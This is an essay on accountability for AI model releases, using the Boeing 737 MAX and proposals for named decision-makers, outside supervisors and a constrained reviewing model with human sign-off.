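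The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company's own employees check its work. The US aviation regulator has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing had installed software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The software wrongly pushed the nose down on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

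A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to this fault in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the regulator knew about the test but didn't tell the regulator. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents in this role reported possible undue pressure from the company.

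The regulator itself certified the aircraft, so the document carried a public official's approval. But the knowledge that should have led to a refusal stayed inside Boeing, with employees whose pay depended on the company. Congress has since required the regulator to approve each company employee who acts on the regulator's behalf, and has set penalties for interfering with them.

### Three measures for AI companies

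*Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) draws on precedents like these. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, and to answer for failing to do so. It proposes three measures.

**Every consequential decision has a named person on record.** Before anyone acts, the record states who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still undo it. The outcome goes in later. The record must name a person because a committee or job title can't explain a decision. If the outcome is bad, a public review judges whether that person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. It doesn't judge by the outcome alone, because that would reward people for avoiding difficult cases, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients.

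An outside supervisor would keep a team inside the laboratory, with an employee's access but funded by all participating laboratories through a shared fund. The team could halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. METR has the access at Anthropic but cannot stop anything. The power to halt actions isn't enough on its own either. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

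For each new generation of models, the laboratory would publish how long the models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope the team had set beforehand. Comparing the two times shows whether checking is falling behind, but it doesn't measure safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. The laboratory would also state in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next step.

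A laboratory could start publishing its records and times next week without anyone's agreement. The power to stop a release would come later, by contract and eventually by law, and would take effect only once enough laboratories had signed. That condition answers the objection that the first company to accept such a stop would lose to its competitors, but it also makes the strongest measure depend on rivals agreeing.

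The evidence for the proposal is thin. *Who Can Say No?* lists fifty older mechanisms, from juries to flight recorders, but says that they only illustrate the idea and don't prove it would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Who answers for which part?

A name on the final decision doesn't show who was responsible for the tests or the deadline. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues at the University of York record this in diagrams made of statements. Each statement names an actor, the decision, action or omission the actor is responsible for, and the sense in which they are responsible. The senses are having a task, causing something, being morally answerable for it, and being legally liable. An AI system can have a task and can cause harm, but only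 people and institutions can be answerable.

The method uses two versions of each diagram. The first shows the plan. For the second, safety engineers ask what would happen if each task were late, insufficient or only partly complete, and who would then answer for what. A test of the method on the self-driving Uber crash in Arizona found that other people's failures had increased the burden on the safety driver. She could have become a "liability sink", much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

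In Ryan and colleagues' other example, which is forward-looking, an AI tool predicts whether a patient with diabetes will develop complications within six months. Its training data contained about 20 times as many records from the least deprived patients as from the most deprived, and more of the deprived patients' values were missing (about 15%, compared with 5%). The diagram showed that nobody had the job of collecting data for training, because clinic staff had kept the records for ordinary care. They therefore gave the developer the new task of compensating for the bias. An acceptance procedure could also leave a task unassigned, for instance if everyone assumed that somebody else had checked the reviewing model's past errors.

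Ryan and colleagues report encouraging comments from experts, but no safety team has yet tested the method in a formal trial. They designed it for systems with a particular job, such as cars and medical tools, and left general-purpose models for later. The method seems fairly easy to adapt to those models, because its diagram shows the people around the AI system more than the system itself.

### The fatal release, with a better procedure

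The company in the running example could keep its reviewing model and still give the injured someone who can answer them. The roles might look like this:

| Actor | Task | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model | Checks the assessment and all the data, and recommends a verdict | Nothing, though it may cause an error |
| Head of testing | Chooses the tests and keeps the records | Gaps in the evidence |
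| Responsible officer | Checks the key claims, then accepts, refuses or asks for more tests | Her reasons for accepting this model |
| Chief executive | Chooses the reviewing model and sets the timetable | Both choices, under a public promise made beforehand |
| Outside supervisor | Can stop the release | Failing to stop it after a clear warning |

The reviewing model may search the data, criticise the assessment and recommend a verdict. It must also write the best case against its own verdict and list the claims that verdict depends on. It can't release anything, change its own instructions or edit the record. If it recommends refusal, the officer can overrule it only by giving written reasons, which the supervisor sees before the release.

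The officer gets ten working days instead of four hours. At five minutes a page, reading the 200-page assessment takes about 17 of her 70 working hours, which leaves 53 for checking. She can't check everything in that time. If the assessment rests on 40 claims and she picks five at random, she has only a one-in-eight chance of picking any particular false one. So her own experts, who don't report to the team that built the model, help her find the claims that would do the most harm if false. They rerun the tests behind those claims from the original data, without using the reviewing model.

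The company also has to know whether her check works. From time to time, the head of testing gives her an assessment of an old model with a serious flaw hidden in it, without telling her. If she finds the flaw in 12 of 20 cases, she catches about 60% of such flaws, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. This rough estimate is much better than assuming that a senior person with enough time will catch serious flaws.

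Anyone who worked on the model or its assessment can object, and so can the officer's experts. An objection goes to the officer and the supervisor at once, and the release waits until someone has answered it in writing. The supervisor keeps the objector's name confidential. Before the release, the company records the evidence, the objections and answers, the exact version of the reviewing model and its instructions, the claims the officer checked, and her reasons. The supervisor holds a copy that the company can't alter.

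After an error, the company withdraws the model if it still can, and the supervisor suspends the reviewing model. Other people then recheck every model that this version of the reviewing model approved, because it may have missed the same flaw in all of them. The officer explains her decision, and the chief executive explains his choice of reviewing model and the timetable. An outside panel decides whether each of them took reasonable care. The company compensates the injured without waiting for that verdict. If the company retrains the reviewing model, it has to test the new version before using it.

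The fatal release might still happen. The reviewing model's assessment of the danger was as careful as anyone's could have been, and the officer's experts might rerun the relevant test and get the same reassuring result. But the officer could tell the injured which claim ruled out the danger, how her experts tested it and why she believed it. If she had not had that claim checked, she could explain why she thought others mattered more. The injured may not accept her reasons, but they could dispute them.

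Under this arrangement, several people can stop a release, so several would be responsible for a bad one. Each of them answers for a different part, as the table shows. Braham and van Hees accept this kind of divided responsibility.

### What would it cost?

The most obvious drawback is delay. A company that accepts 20 models a year and gives each one two weeks needs 40 weeks of an officer's time, so it would have to appoint more officers or release fewer models. Delay also keeps people from benefiting from safe models. The company can reduce the delay by giving the officer access during testing, before the assessment is finished, and by using the full procedure only for models that could do serious harm.

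Officers may also refuse too often. Suppose a bad approval would be 1,000 times as bad for an officer as a needless refusal. If she thinks only of herself, she will refuse any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. For a fairly minor danger, a bad approval might be only 50 times as bad for the public as a needless refusal, so refusing would make sense only above 1 in 50. For a possible catastrophe, she would be too willing to approve, because no penalty she could suffer would match the harm. Judging her by how she decided and requiring written reasons for refusals help with both problems. Letting her ask for more tests gives her an alternative to blocking the model when she is unsure.

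A named person is also easy to blame. Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot, was the only individual prosecutors took to trial over the 737 MAX. They charged him with deceiving the regulator about the software. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The record kept under the new procedure wouldn't protect the officer from blame in the first news reports, but it would give her a better defence than her predecessor with four hours, because it would show what she checked and who set the timetable.

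The hardest problem to avoid is that people will sign without understanding what they are signing. Executives who certify accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley often ask their subordinates to sign similar statements first, and those subordinates may ask theirs. This can expose problems, but it can also produce a stack of signatures from people who each trusted the person below them. The officer's experts could fall into the same habit of trust, especially if the reviewing model is nearly always right. As models become more complex, the officer may also find fewer of the hidden flaws, however hard she works. If the share she found fell from 60% to 5%, the company would have to give her more help, hold back models she couldn't check, or admit publicly that her signature is no longer much evidence of whether a model is safe.
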